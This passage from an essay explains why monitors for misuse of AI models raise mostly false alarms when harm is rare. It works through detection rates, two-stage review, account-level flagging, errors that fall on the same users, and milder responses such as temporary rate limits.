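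### Why most alarms are false

When harm is rare, even a good monitor mostly flags innocent people. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports figures for monitors that check a model's internal activity for signs of hacking. At a strict setting, one monitor caught 67.6% of harmful cases and flagged 2.0% of traffic. At a looser setting, it caught 78.7% and flagged 5.7%.

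Suppose 100 of 100,000 interactions are harmful. The strict setting catches about 68 of them but flags about 2,000 interactions, so only 3% of its alarms are correct. The looser setting catches 11 more but raises about 3,700 extra alarms, which would take more than 300 hours to check at five minutes each. Isak and Dressman's detectors were tested on a set with many harmful cases, where about 95% of their alarms were correct. Harmful cases are much rarer in ordinary use, so their alarms would be correct much less often.

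False alarms also add to the loss of privacy. If staff check all 2,000 interactions, they read more than 1,900 harmless ones. A second automatic check can reduce that number. If it keeps 90% of the harmful interactions and dismisses 95% of the harmless ones, staff have about 158 left to read, of which 61 are harmful. The gain may be smaller in practice, because two models with similar training can make the same mistakes.

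Judging a whole account also makes heavy users more likely to be wrongly flagged. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless interactions, someone with 500 of them has a 99% chance of at least one flag. A company could wait for more than ten flags before acting, and only about 1% of such users would reach that threshold if the mistakes were random.

Classifiers' mistakes often fall on the same people. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters. A person who plays the game every evening could collect dozens of flags in a month, and a system that adds them up would treat each as further evidence of misuse. Reading the interactions together, as hierarchical summarization does, should help, since a model that sees the whole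 month can recognize that the flagged requests are about a game.

It is hard to tell from public figures how often companies punish the wrong people. Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and receiving 35,000 appeals, about one for every twenty bans. Appeals are a poor measure of wrongful bans because some innocent people don't appeal and some fraudsters do. The bans also cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how well the company recognizes aggregate harm.

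A company's mistakes do less damage if it chooses a milder response. Anthropic can warn a user, or switch off computer use for an account while leaving the rest of Claude available. In the example with two checks, an account had a 39% chance of being a click farm. A temporary limit of 50 clicks an hour would make a click farm much less profitable, while a website tester would keep the account but have to work more slowly until someone reviewed it.
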